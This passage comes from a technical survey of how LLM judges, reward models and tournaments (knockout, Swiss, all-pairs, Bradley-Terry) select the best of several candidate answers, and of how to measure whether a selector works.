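A judge still has to work out which side is right. Zhao and colleagues tested this with pairs of one right and one wrong solution, taken from cases that had caused trouble in their earlier experiments. GPT-4o chose correctly in 43% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 56%, where guessing would give 50%. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 84.5%. This helps explain why the 2023 method had the model judge only consistency, while GenSelect, which used reasoning models, could have them pick the best solution. All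 these models are now old, and the test used pairs rather than long lists.

### What can go wrong in one prompt

Adding candidates to a prompt can make the judge less accurate even when the prompt isn't too long for it. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models with between 5 and 160 options, only one of them correct, in tasks such as finding a relevant passage or making a diagnosis. Accuracy fell as the number of options grew. Length alone did not explain the drop. When the researchers added 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text instead of more options, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 88.0% on one task, although it fell by 8.5 points on another.

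With more options, the models became less confident in the right one and increasingly favoured options near the start of the list. At 160 options, the Llama model's accuracy rose by about 20 points when it chose within small groups first, and combining its choices from several shuffled lists helped about as much. Most of the models were small, and the options were not worked solutions. GenSelect's accuracy stayed steady from two to sixteen candidates, which suggests a reasoning model can handle lists of that length, at least in mathematics.

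A judge that outputs only the number of the winning answer also gives no indication of how close the decision was. Scoring each answer separately shows the winner's margin and lets a system decline to answer if every score is low. GenSelect always returns a candidate, even though all 64 solutions were wrong for 15% of the problems in its main experiment. NVIDIA's selectors were trained only on sets of candidates that included a correct solution, so they had no examples of sets without one. Running the selection several times gives some idea of the judge's confidence, but it multiplies the compute needed.

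Judging can also be slow. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, report that GenSelect takes about 130 seconds to judge sixteen candidates. Their own selector, a single-layer network, takes 0.006 seconds. It reads the generator's internal states for all the candidates' answers together and estimates the chance that each is right. It can therefore use agreement between candidates without writing any text, and a system can compare its scores with a threshold. Unlike GenSelect, it needs training and access to the generator's internal states.

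Most of the evidence for single-prompt selection comes from problems with a short, checkable answer, where contradictions are easy to find. On proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues found no clear winner between GenSelect in pairs and marking each proof separately. In *Reinforced Agent*, a 2026 study of tool-using AI agents, choosing directly among five possible actions did slightly worse than grading each one. Average success rates were 47.3% and 52.5% for direct choice with two different prompts, 51.0% and 53.8% for grading, and 48.7% for GPT-4o with no selector.

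## How does a tournament of paired comparisons choose?

In each match of a tournament, a judge reads the question and two candidate answers and picks the better one, so the prompt stays short however many candidates there are. But n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and tournament formats differ mainly in how many of them the judge compares.

### Formats and their costs

A knockout, or single elimination, pairs the candidates at random, drops every loser and repeats until one is left. Each match removes one candidate, so n candidates take n − 1 matches. In a running champion format, the first candidate meets the second, the winner meets the third, and so on, which also takes n − 1 matches. In an all-pairs tournament, every candidate meets every other, and the one with the most wins is chosen.

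In a Swiss tournament, no candidate is eliminated. *SABER-Math* (2026) describes one in which an LLM judge compares 150 documents. The first round pairs documents at random, and each later round pairs documents that have similar numbers of wins and have not met before. A Bradley-Terry fit can then find the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. If two candidates each win three matches out of five, the one that faced stronger opponents gets the higher score. *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks models rather than answers, uses provisional scores to choose the pairings and a Bradley-Terry fit over all the matches for the final ratings.

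Pairings can also be random throughout. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) pairs each candidate with four random others and combines the results with a Bradley-Terry fit. The table shows how many matches each format needs.

| Format | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates | Rounds in sequence for 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | 63 | 6 |
| Running champion | 7 | 15 | 63 | 63 |
| Four random opponents each | 16 | 32 | 128 | 1 |
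| Swiss, log₂ n rounds | 12 | 32 | 192 | 6 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 2,016 | 1 |

Matches in the same round can run at the same time, but each round has to wait for the previous one to finish. If a comparison takes a minute and there are enough machines, a knockout among 64 candidates takes six minutes and a running champion takes over an hour. Comparing all pairs takes one minute but requires 32 times as many comparisons as either.

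The extra matches in a short Swiss tournament do little to find the winner. With eight candidates and three rounds, four are unbeaten after the first round, two after the second and one after the third. That candidate has beaten an unbeaten opponent in every round, as a knockout winner does, and the five matches that a knockout would not play only rank the other candidates. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes that if the better player always wins, this format gets first and last place right but not the middle places. The middle places matter when ranking models, and *PsychePass* (2026) found that four Swiss rounds came close to the all-pairs ranking at about half the cost. For choosing a single answer, a Swiss tournament offers little more than a knockout unless it runs more than log₂ n rounds or uses graded verdicts.

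Other formats concentrate comparisons where they are most useful. *V₁* (2026) allocates more comparisons to pairs that are hard to separate. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a tournament that arranges the candidates in a random ring, compares neighbours, and then uses the few best as reference points for the others.

### What a knockout does to the odds

Suppose a share f of the candidates is right, and the judge picks the right one from a mixed pair with probability p. The winner of a match is right if both candidates were right, which has probability f², or if the pair was mixed and the judge chose well. After one round, the share of right candidates is therefore

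f′ = f² + 2f(1 − f)p

With p = 0.8 and a start of 50%, the first round gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65%. The table shows the results of applying the formula repeatedly, with all figures in percentages.

| Candidates | Winner right, starting from 50% | Winner right, starting from 10% | pass@n, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 15 | 19 |
| 4 | 79 | 23 | 34 |
| 8 | 89 | 34 | 57 |
| 16 | 95 | 47 | 81 |
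| 64 | 99 | 76 | 99.9 |

Let p be the probability that the judge picks the right answer over a wrong one. When right answers are rare, each round multiplies their share by almost 2p, or 1.6 if p = 0.8. When they are common, each round multiplies the share of wrong answers by about 2(1 − p), or 0.4 for the same judge. A judge that guesses, with p = 0.5, leaves the share of right answers unchanged, and a worse judge lowers it. With p = 0.4, if each of eight candidates has a 50% chance of being right, the winner has a 35% chance.

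A running-champion format picks the right answer less often than a knockout with the same number of matches. If one of eight candidates is right, it has to win three matches in a knockout, which happens 51% of the time. In a running-champion format, it needs seven wins if it comes first and only one if it comes last. Averaged over all positions, it wins 42% of the time.

Like the formula for pass@n, this one applies to a single question and gives misleading results when applied to averages. Guan and Du tested GPT-5.2 on naming a legal destination square for the last move of a chess game. Single answers were right 57.3% of the time, and the judges preferred the right answer in 87.9% of mixed pairs. Putting those averages into the formula gives 97% accuracy for eight candidates, but the actual knockout reached 70.0%, mainly because one problem in five had no right candidate.

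### Errors that repeat

The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If they are, taking the majority of five verdicts on each match raises p from 0.8 to 0.94. With eight candidates that each have a 10% chance of being correct, the tournament then picks a correct answer 50% of the time instead of 34%.

A judge with 80% accuracy might always be right about four-fifths of the pairs and always wrong about the rest, in which case asking it five times about each pair and taking the majority verdict changes nothing. Repetition can even make the result worse. If the judge picks the right candidate from a particular pair only 30% of the time, a majority of five verdicts picks it 16% of the time. *LLM-as-an-Improver* points out that how much repetition reduces the noise depends on how dependent the calls are on one another. Every call to one judge puts the same two texts through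 the same model, so an argument that misleads it once is likely to mislead it again.

A judge can also repeat the same error across matches. In the circle problem, a judge that overlooks the missing rotations will tend to prefer every solution ending in 8 to the one ending in 56. The right answer then has little chance of winning, whichever solution it is paired with.

### A guarantee, and its conditions

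In their paper on provable scaling laws, Chen and colleagues proved that a knockout can make failure as unlikely as you want on a given question, under two conditions. The generator must have some chance, p_gen, of producing a right answer. And for every possible pair of a right and a wrong solution, the judge must pick the right one with probability at least p_comp, which must be above 0.5. With N candidates and K independent verdicts per match,

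P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a given correct candidate loses one of its matches. Both shrink exponentially, the first as N grows and the second as K grows. With p_gen = 0.1, p_comp = 0.8, 64 candidates and 32 verdicts per match, the terms are 0.1% and 1.9%, so the knockout succeeds at least about 98% of the time, using 2,016 verdicts. With four verdicts per match, the bound on the chance of failure exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

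A second theorem keeps K fixed and increases only the number of candidates, N. Its proof uses the formula for f′, and the failure rate falls as a power of N, which is slower than in the first theorem. For the same generator and judge, with one verdict per match, the theorem guarantees 95% success with 8,192 candidates. This guarantee is cautious, because applying the formula round by round gives a success rate above 95% with 512 candidates.

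The judge must do better than chance on every pair of one right and one wrong solution, which is a demanding condition. If it prefers even one kind of wrong solution to right ones, the guarantee fails, and more verdicts then make the wrong result more certain. Chen and colleagues expect this mostly on questions of knowledge. A judge can check two calculations against each other, but comparing two conflicting claims does not help if it does not know the fact in question.

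They also analysed a league, in which each candidate meets K random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. Its guarantee requires that the generator sometimes produces a correct solution with a higher average win rate than any wrong one. Such a solution can still be chosen if it consistently loses to one particular opponent, whereas meeting that opponent in a knockout would eliminate it. The league fails if a wrong solution beats almost every other candidate. Some questions meet the knockout's conditions but not the league's, and others meet only the league's.

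Experiments on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 together to write and judge the answers. A knockout raised accuracy from 45% to 55% as the number of candidates grew to 64. With eight candidates and about 40 model calls, it already did better than a majority vote over 64. With Llama 3.1 alone, the knockout did not consistently beat the vote. On the questions where the conditions seemed to hold, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off, probably because the test for the conditions was approximate. The league did about as well as the knockout, and four or five opponents per candidate worked as well as all fifteen. The experiments did not compare either method with a reward model.

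### Training a judge for matches

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of mathematical solutions. The model writes out its reasoning and then marks each solution as correct or incorrect, so it can also accept or reject both. The training data came from knockout tournaments judged by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both of Gemini's marks were right in 1.3 million of the 2.2 million recorded comparisons, and filtering for format left 432,000.

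The knockout tournament pairs only candidates with different final answers. If the judge accepts only one solution, that one advances. If it accepts both, one advances at random, and if it rejects both, both are eliminated. The tournament stops early once all the remaining candidates have the same final answer, since further matches could not change the result.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three generators and over 16, 32 and 64 candidates.

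| Selector | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional reward model on each test | 66.3 | 30.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 73.0 | 33.9 |

The knockout clearly beat voting on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but its advantage was small on the harder Olympiad Bench, where voting did better in two of the nine settings. Its gain over reward models was largest on difficult problems. In the second-hardest quarter of MATH-500, with solutions from a small Llama model, the knockout solved 62% of the problems and a process reward model solved 43%.

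Reading solutions in pairs does not explain all of this. One of the reward models in the comparison also read two solutions together, but it gave scores without writing any reasoning and had the lowest average on MATH-500. For a better test, Liu and colleagues trained a critic that reasoned about one solution at a time, using the same problems and computing budget as for the pairwise judge. With training equal, the pairwise judge had a modest lead. It judged correctness accurately 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the critic. When choosing among 64 candidates, the pairwise judge solved 79.2% of problems. The critic solved 78.6% when a vote followed its verdicts, and 76.4% when the candidate it scored highest won. With 16 candidates, picking the critic's highest score was slightly better than the knockout, by 78.6% to 78.3%.

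### Separate criteria for each match

Guan and Du's aspect-wise pairwise tournament uses no training. In each match, the same model acts as five judges, each with different instructions. For mathematics, the five judges separately compare the candidates' use of units, mistakes, overall quality, domain knowledge and handling of special cases. Each judge sees the pair in both orders and can abstain. The candidate with more votes advances, and ties are broken at random.

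The test used 150 AIME and 93 HMMT problems. GPT-5.2 generated eight candidates per problem, and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Selector | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 |
| Knockout, one general verdict per match | 66.7 | 28.0 |
| Knockout, five general verdicts per match | 69.3 | 31.2 |
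| Five criteria, judging each candidate separately | 78.0 | 36.6 |
| Knockout, five criteria per match | 82.7 | 39.8 |

Asking the general question "which solution is better?" five times instead of once gained less than three points on AIME, while asking about five different criteria instead gained another 13 points. Guan and Du's explanation is that repeated answers from one general judge tend to share the same errors, while judges with different tasks make different ones. But telling a model to look for calculation errors may simply be a better prompt than asking which solution it prefers. Accuracy rose steadily as they added criteria, and no single criterion accounted for most of the gain, which supports their explanation.

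The criteria mattered more than the pairing. Judging each candidate separately on the five criteria did better than any knockout that used a general question. The full method scored 4.7 points higher than this separate judging on AIME (95% interval 1.3 to 10.7) and 3.2 points higher on HMMT, where the interval includes zero.

With sixteen candidates per problem, the method nearly always chose a right answer in mathematics when one was available. It solved 85.3% of the AIME problems and missed an available right answer on 1.3%. The other 13.4% had no right candidate. In Humanity's Last Exam, 28% of the multiple-choice questions had a right candidate, and the method chose one for a little over half of those. This fits the expectation that comparison helps less when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. Some of the right candidates may also have been lucky guesses with poor reasoning, which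 gave the judge no reason to prefer them.

Written criteria also let a user change what counts as better. Adding a conciseness judge with three times the normal weight shortened the chosen AIME solutions by 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.2. Accuracy on AIME and HMMT fell by at most three problems.

### The luck of the draw

In a knockout, a correct candidate may be eliminated early because it meets a strong opponent or another correct candidate. When Guan and Du repeated their tournaments with five random draws, GPT-5.2's score ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% on AIME and from 36.6% to 40.9% on HMMT. The lowest HMMT score is no better than the score from judging candidates separately, so a lucky draw could account for much of the tournament's small lead on HMMT.

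PairJudge RM pairs candidates with different answers, so fewer matches are wasted on candidates that agree. Suppose four of eight candidates are right, and the judge picks a right candidate over a wrong one with probability p = 0.8. If each right candidate meets a wrong one, 80% of the first-round winners are right on average, compared with 67% for random pairs. But the rule can hurt a right answer that is rare. If one candidate has the right answer, 56, and the other seven all answer 8, the seven cannot play each other, so the right candidate has to beat them all. With independent errors, its chance of winning is 0.8⁷, or 21%, compared with 51% in an ordinary knockout, where it needs only three wins.

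*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. It compares a knockout between different answers with an all-pairs Bradley-Terry rating of the answers, using solutions to AIME 2025 from the weakest models in a large collection. The judge was a small open-weight model, and the figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Solutions from | Random choice | Majority vote | Knockout | All pairs, Bradley-Terry |
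|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weakest models | 11.2 | 19.6 | 9.3 | 27.0 |
| 10 weakest | 26.9 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 60.0 |
| 20 weakest | 40.9 | 71.5 | 69.4 | 70.7 |
| 30 weakest | 52.1 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 60.7 |

With the three weakest models, the knockout did worse than picking at random, but with thirty it beat the all-pairs rating by 23 points. A likely reason is that a common answer enters the knockout many times, while the all-pairs rating counts each distinct answer once. As with majority voting, this helps only when the most common answer is right. In one problem that Yao and colleagues describe, the right answer, 254, was eliminated in the second round after losing narrowly to 128. Their method, which combines all the comparisons with separate scores, chose 254.

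The draw can also decide the result when the judge's preferences are circular. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a knockout with these three candidates, the one that skips the first round always wins. If A skips it, for example, B beats C and then loses to A. With a running champion, the last candidate to enter wins. An all-pairs tournament at least reveals the circle, because each candidate has one win.

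Such circles were uncommon in Guan and Du's tests, where 89–98% of groups of three had a consistent order, depending on the criterion and the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that circles depend on how well the judge reasons, and that a major cause is the judge's sensitivity to which of the two answers comes first.

On the chess task with GPT-5.2, Guan and Du compared the formats directly, using eight candidates for each of 300 problems.

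| Format | Matches | Problems solved (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0 | 56 |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 70.3 | 57 |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.3 | 66 |
| All pairs | 28 | 75.7 | 81 |

As expected, the short Swiss tournament did about as well as the knockout. Guan and Du conclude that a knockout captures most of the benefit of comparing all pairs, but measured by recovery, it missed a good deal of that benefit. Comparing all pairs solved 17 more problems, with four times as many matches. Double elimination, which removes a candidate only after two defeats, was tested on a second chess task, where an engine rated the moves. It was slightly better than a knockout with Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly worse with GPT-5.2.

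### Paying for the matches

A tournament takes more computation than the number of matches suggests, because each match may need several calls and each call contains two solutions. With eight candidates, five criteria and each pair shown in both orders, a knockout needs 70 calls, compared with 40 for judging each candidate once on each criterion. If a problem takes 200 tokens and a solution 2,000, the knockout uses 294,000 input tokens and separate judging uses 88,000. Comparing all pairs would use nearly 1.2 million. Guan and Du put the input to their method at up to about four times that of separate judging.

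Processing input costs less than generating output, though. At the prices Yao and colleagues give for one open-weight model, an output token costs 4.6 times as much as an input token. A judge that answers briefly can therefore cost little compared with generating long solutions, but one that reasons at length before each verdict loses that advantage. Comparing distinct answers instead of individual candidates also saves many comparisons. If sixteen candidates give four different answers, there are six pairs to compare instead of 120.

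For hard problems the expense can be worthwhile. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gave models the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged them itself in a knockout. GPT-5 did best, averaging 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal, and its 24 final answers cost about $200. One grader's impression, from a brief review of some of the original proofs, was that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection. The grader also noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the chosen ones but contained more factual errors.

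## How can one tell whether a selector works?

Developers usually check a judge or reward model by comparing its scores with reference labels from people, a stronger model or an answer key. They often summarise the result as a correlation, which is 1 when scores and labels rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. A judge can have a high correlation and still be poor at selection. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge that recognises these prompts will match the labels well overall. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so recognising these prompts doesn't help the judge choose between the answers.

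### Averages and deviations

You can split any score into the average for its prompt and the candidate's deviation from that average:

score of a candidate = mean score for the prompt + deviation

The labels split in the same way. All the candidates for a prompt share the same mean, so only the deviations determine which one is selected. The within-prompt correlation compares the deviations in the scores with the deviations in the labels. In the table, an invented judge scores three answers to an easy question and three to a hard one.

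| Question | Candidate | True quality | Judge's score | Deviation in quality | Deviation in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Easy | C | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Hard | A | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Hard | B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Hard | C | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Over all six answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.91, because the judge's average score for each question equals the average quality of its answers. But the within-prompt correlation is zero. The judge picks B both times, and B is only as good as the average answer to its question, so the judge achieves none of the possible gain over random choice, and recovery is 0%.

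A low overall correlation can be just as misleading, because a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores include arbitrary constants that can differ from prompt to prompt. These constants can lower the correlation without changing any of the selected answers.

### GPT-5 as judge on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured the gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious answers: two from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion. GPT-5 marked each answer separately from 0 to 100. Its marks correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain (95% interval 18.9 to 23.3).

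Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's marks. The overall correlation therefore mostly reflected these differences, which are irrelevant to choosing among answers to the same prompt.

Ties were also a problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks and gave both answers the same mark in 67% of pairs, while the labels tied in 16%. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top mark, so the final choice usually depended partly on chance. In a pilot on 500 prompts, averaging five marks per answer reduced that figure to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points. Breaking the ties evidently helped little because the marks held so little information about which answer was better.

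Landesberg also tested five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6 |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, so it was a fair guide to which judge was better on this data, but it did not reliably show how much selection with a given judge would gain. A developer can also raise it without improving selection. When Landesberg rescaled the judges' marks to fit the labels without changing the order of the marks, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average and recovery hardly changed.

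Including easy decisions also inflates a judge's scores. The data contained a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. When this answer was included, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four. Recovery figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the candidates differ in quality by similar amounts.

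All these figures also depend on the labels, which are only a proxy for quality and which Landesberg took as given from an earlier evaluation project.

### Pairs instead of marks

GPT-5 could often choose between two answers that it had scored equally. Landesberg asked it which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, allowing ties, and compared its choices with its separate scores for the same answers.

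| Method | Ties (%) | Agreement with labels, ties excluded (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marks | 59.8 | 75.2 | 21.1 |
| Direct comparison | 3.9 | 81.1 | 61.2 |

Scoring each answer separately produced a tie in 3,662 pairs where one answer was labelled better. Direct comparison gave a verdict on nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Across the test, its accuracy rose from 66.3% for answers close in quality to 94.1% for answers far apart. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which raises recovery for both methods.

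Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and the evidence on whether direct comparison helps with four is contradictory. When Landesberg counted wins in the available pairs, recovery was 51.3%, against 20.7% for separate marks on the same prompts. But hardly any of those prompts had verdicts on all six possible pairs. In a stricter test with all six, switching from separate marks to direct comparison lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, while more than doubling the number of tokens.

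GPT-5's 79.8% with separate marks is far above its 21.0% in the main test, which suggests that the 40 prompts were unusual or that the set-up differed in some other way. Small samples are also very noisy. Landesberg estimated that labelling a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts would put GPT-5's recovery at 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 40 prompts would leave an uncertainty of roughly 20 points either way. Measuring recovery to within a few points requires labels for well over 500 prompts.

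The main test also differs from ordinary best-of-n because its four answers did not all come from the same generator under the same instructions. Landesberg ran a pilot closer to normal use, with four samples from one Llama model, GPT-4.1-mini as judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so this figure is only suggestive. A larger test used 512 mathematics problems with 32 solutions each, labelled by whether they were correct. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, but recovery was still only 30%.

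### Benchmarks that test selection

Most benchmarks for reward models count how often the better of two answers gets the higher score. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) added a best-of-n test, in which each prompt has one winning answer and at least two losing ones. A selector passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser. Fourteen language models answered about 3,200 real user prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers to decide the winners.

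The table shows results, as percentages, for some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. The helpfulness tests use ordinary requests, and the harmlessness tests use prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer.

| Selector | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-n | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
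| Skywork reward model, 8B | 78.1 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 |

Much of the drop in accuracy from pairs to best-of-n comes from having to get several comparisons right instead of one. If GPT-4o is right about 81.5% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will rank a winner above two losers 66% of the time and above three 54% of the time, so its actual score of 63.9% doesn't show that extra candidates confused it.

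The best-of-n test reveals differences that the test on pairs misses. On harmlessness, Mixtral and Gemini were almost level on pairs, but Mixtral was 19 points ahead on best-of-n. One possible reason is that Mixtral's errors fell in fewer sets of answers. Three errors in one set count as one failure, but three errors spread over three sets count as three. Zhou and colleagues also used the selectors for best-of-n on other benchmarks, and the best-of-n test predicted the results better than the test on pairs did.

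GPT-4 supplied the labels, which limits how much the scores can show. When people compared 200 pairs of answers, they agreed with GPT-4 on about 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. A selector's agreement with GPT-4 above 80% may therefore partly reflect GPT-4's own preferences, and the selector with the best overall score, GPT-4o, is closely related to GPT-4.

RewardBench 2, a common test for reward models, can also be used to test selection among four answers. In Landesberg's tests, scoring each answer separately recovered 86.7% of the possible gain on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts, but 31.8% on mathematics problems with four solutions each. A good result on RewardBench 2 is therefore weak evidence that the same method will do well on other candidates.

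Rankings of reward models can also change from one test to another. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of answers for the pairs on which two reward models disagreed most. They did this for every pairing of ten models and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which model was right on each of the resulting 450 pairs. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters came first, agreeing with Claude 91.6% of the time. A newer 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series came last with 24.9%, though it ranked far higher on RewardBench 2.

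The test shows which model to trust when two disagree, at least if you trust Claude's verdicts. It doesn't show that the newer model is wrong three times out of four in normal use. When two models take opposite sides, one of them must be wrong, and the ten models' agreement rates average 50%.

### Finding a planted error

Research reports, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer key, so *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) planted known errors in the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write a report. A language model introduced one specific fault, such as an invented finding or a citation that does not support its claim, and left everything else unchanged. Two trained annotators checked that the fault was present and that the original did not contain it. The resulting 472 pairs cover faults in the agents' reasoning, tool use and final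 reports.

A judge that marked the two versions separately counted as right only if it gave the original a strictly higher mark. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had the best accuracy for faults in reasoning, at 45.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had the best accuracy for tool use, at 54.5%, and for reports, at 47.5%.

A tie counts as a failure, so these figures can be lower than guessing would produce. A judge that gives both versions the same mark every time scores 0%, while one that assigns marks at random scores close to 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on faults in reasoning, almost certainly because it could not tell the versions apart. Its marks, like GPT-5's on the Arena prompts, were too coarse to show a small difference.

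Judges did better when they saw only the relevant step or passage instead of the whole work. On faults in reasoning, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7%. But in practice nobody knows in advance where the fault is, so a judge would have to grade every step. Judges were most accurate when they reasoned in writing and compared the two versions directly, but this was also among the most expensive methods.

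*Time to REFLECT* also includes a best-of-n test, in which each original must score higher than all of four to seven faulty versions. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs, and it fell more for long records of an agent's reasoning and searches than for finished reports. Some drop was inevitable, since beating every faulty version is harder than beating one. The test is also harsher than ordinary best-of-n in one respect, because its candidates are identical except for single planted faults, while independent samples usually differ in many ways.

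### Passing a test without judging content

A selector can do well on a test by picking up on features that happen to go with correct answers. Mahdavi and colleagues demonstrated this on the test set of the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of mathematical proofs written by language models and marked by people. They wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics:

1. If the problem contains the word "triangle", call the proof incorrect.
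2. Otherwise, if the text contains "---", call it correct.
3. Otherwise, call it incorrect.

This rule was right about 65% of the 292 proofs, more than GPT-4.1 and the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Language models often get geometry wrong, so the word "triangle" predicts failure. The string "---" predicts success because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the other models, use it to separate the sections of a proof.

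Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a small classifier, a two-layer network that took as input a 0.6-billion-parameter model's embedding of the problem and proof. The classifier reached 75%, more than five points above Claude Sonnet 4.

The people who marked the proofs were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, so even a perfect judge would lose points where they were wrong. GPT-OSS-120B already scored 87.7% by taking the majority of eight verdicts, and the test can hardly separate judges stronger than that.

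To fix this, Mahdavi and colleagues built a second test from problems with numerical answers. For each problem, they included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions generated by two models. A rule based on the type of problem or on the model that wrote the solution does no better than chance on this set.

Testing a selector on candidates that all answer the same question removes part of the problem, because the word "triangle" cannot then favour one candidate over another. The "---" mark can still favour some candidates if they come from different models. A selector tested on such a mixture may look skilled because it recognises the better model's style, and may lose that advantage when all the candidates come from one model.

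### Choosing between research proposals

Some choices have no answer key, and even experts disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

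At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig et al. kept only these preferences, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The benchmark therefore contains the clearer decisions, and many of the discarded pairs may have no reliable answer.

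The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The others scored as low as 41%, all within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Showing the proposals together made little difference for Fable 5, which agreed with the researchers on 58% of the pairs when it rated the proposals one at a time.

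Only 18 of the 92 pairs had two proposals for the same question, which is the situation in best-of-n. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies it got only about a quarter of the 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions had told the researchers not to focus on that. When they removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on these pairs. In most uses of best-of-n, the user wants the question answered, so this failure may not carry over.

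Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think that future models could match the researchers, partly because Fable 5 did better on pairs written for different questions.

One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess fifteen proposals on their own, an average of six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. A model that disagrees with them may therefore be wrong about the research, or may only be failing to predict their quick impressions.

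## Which way of selecting picks best?

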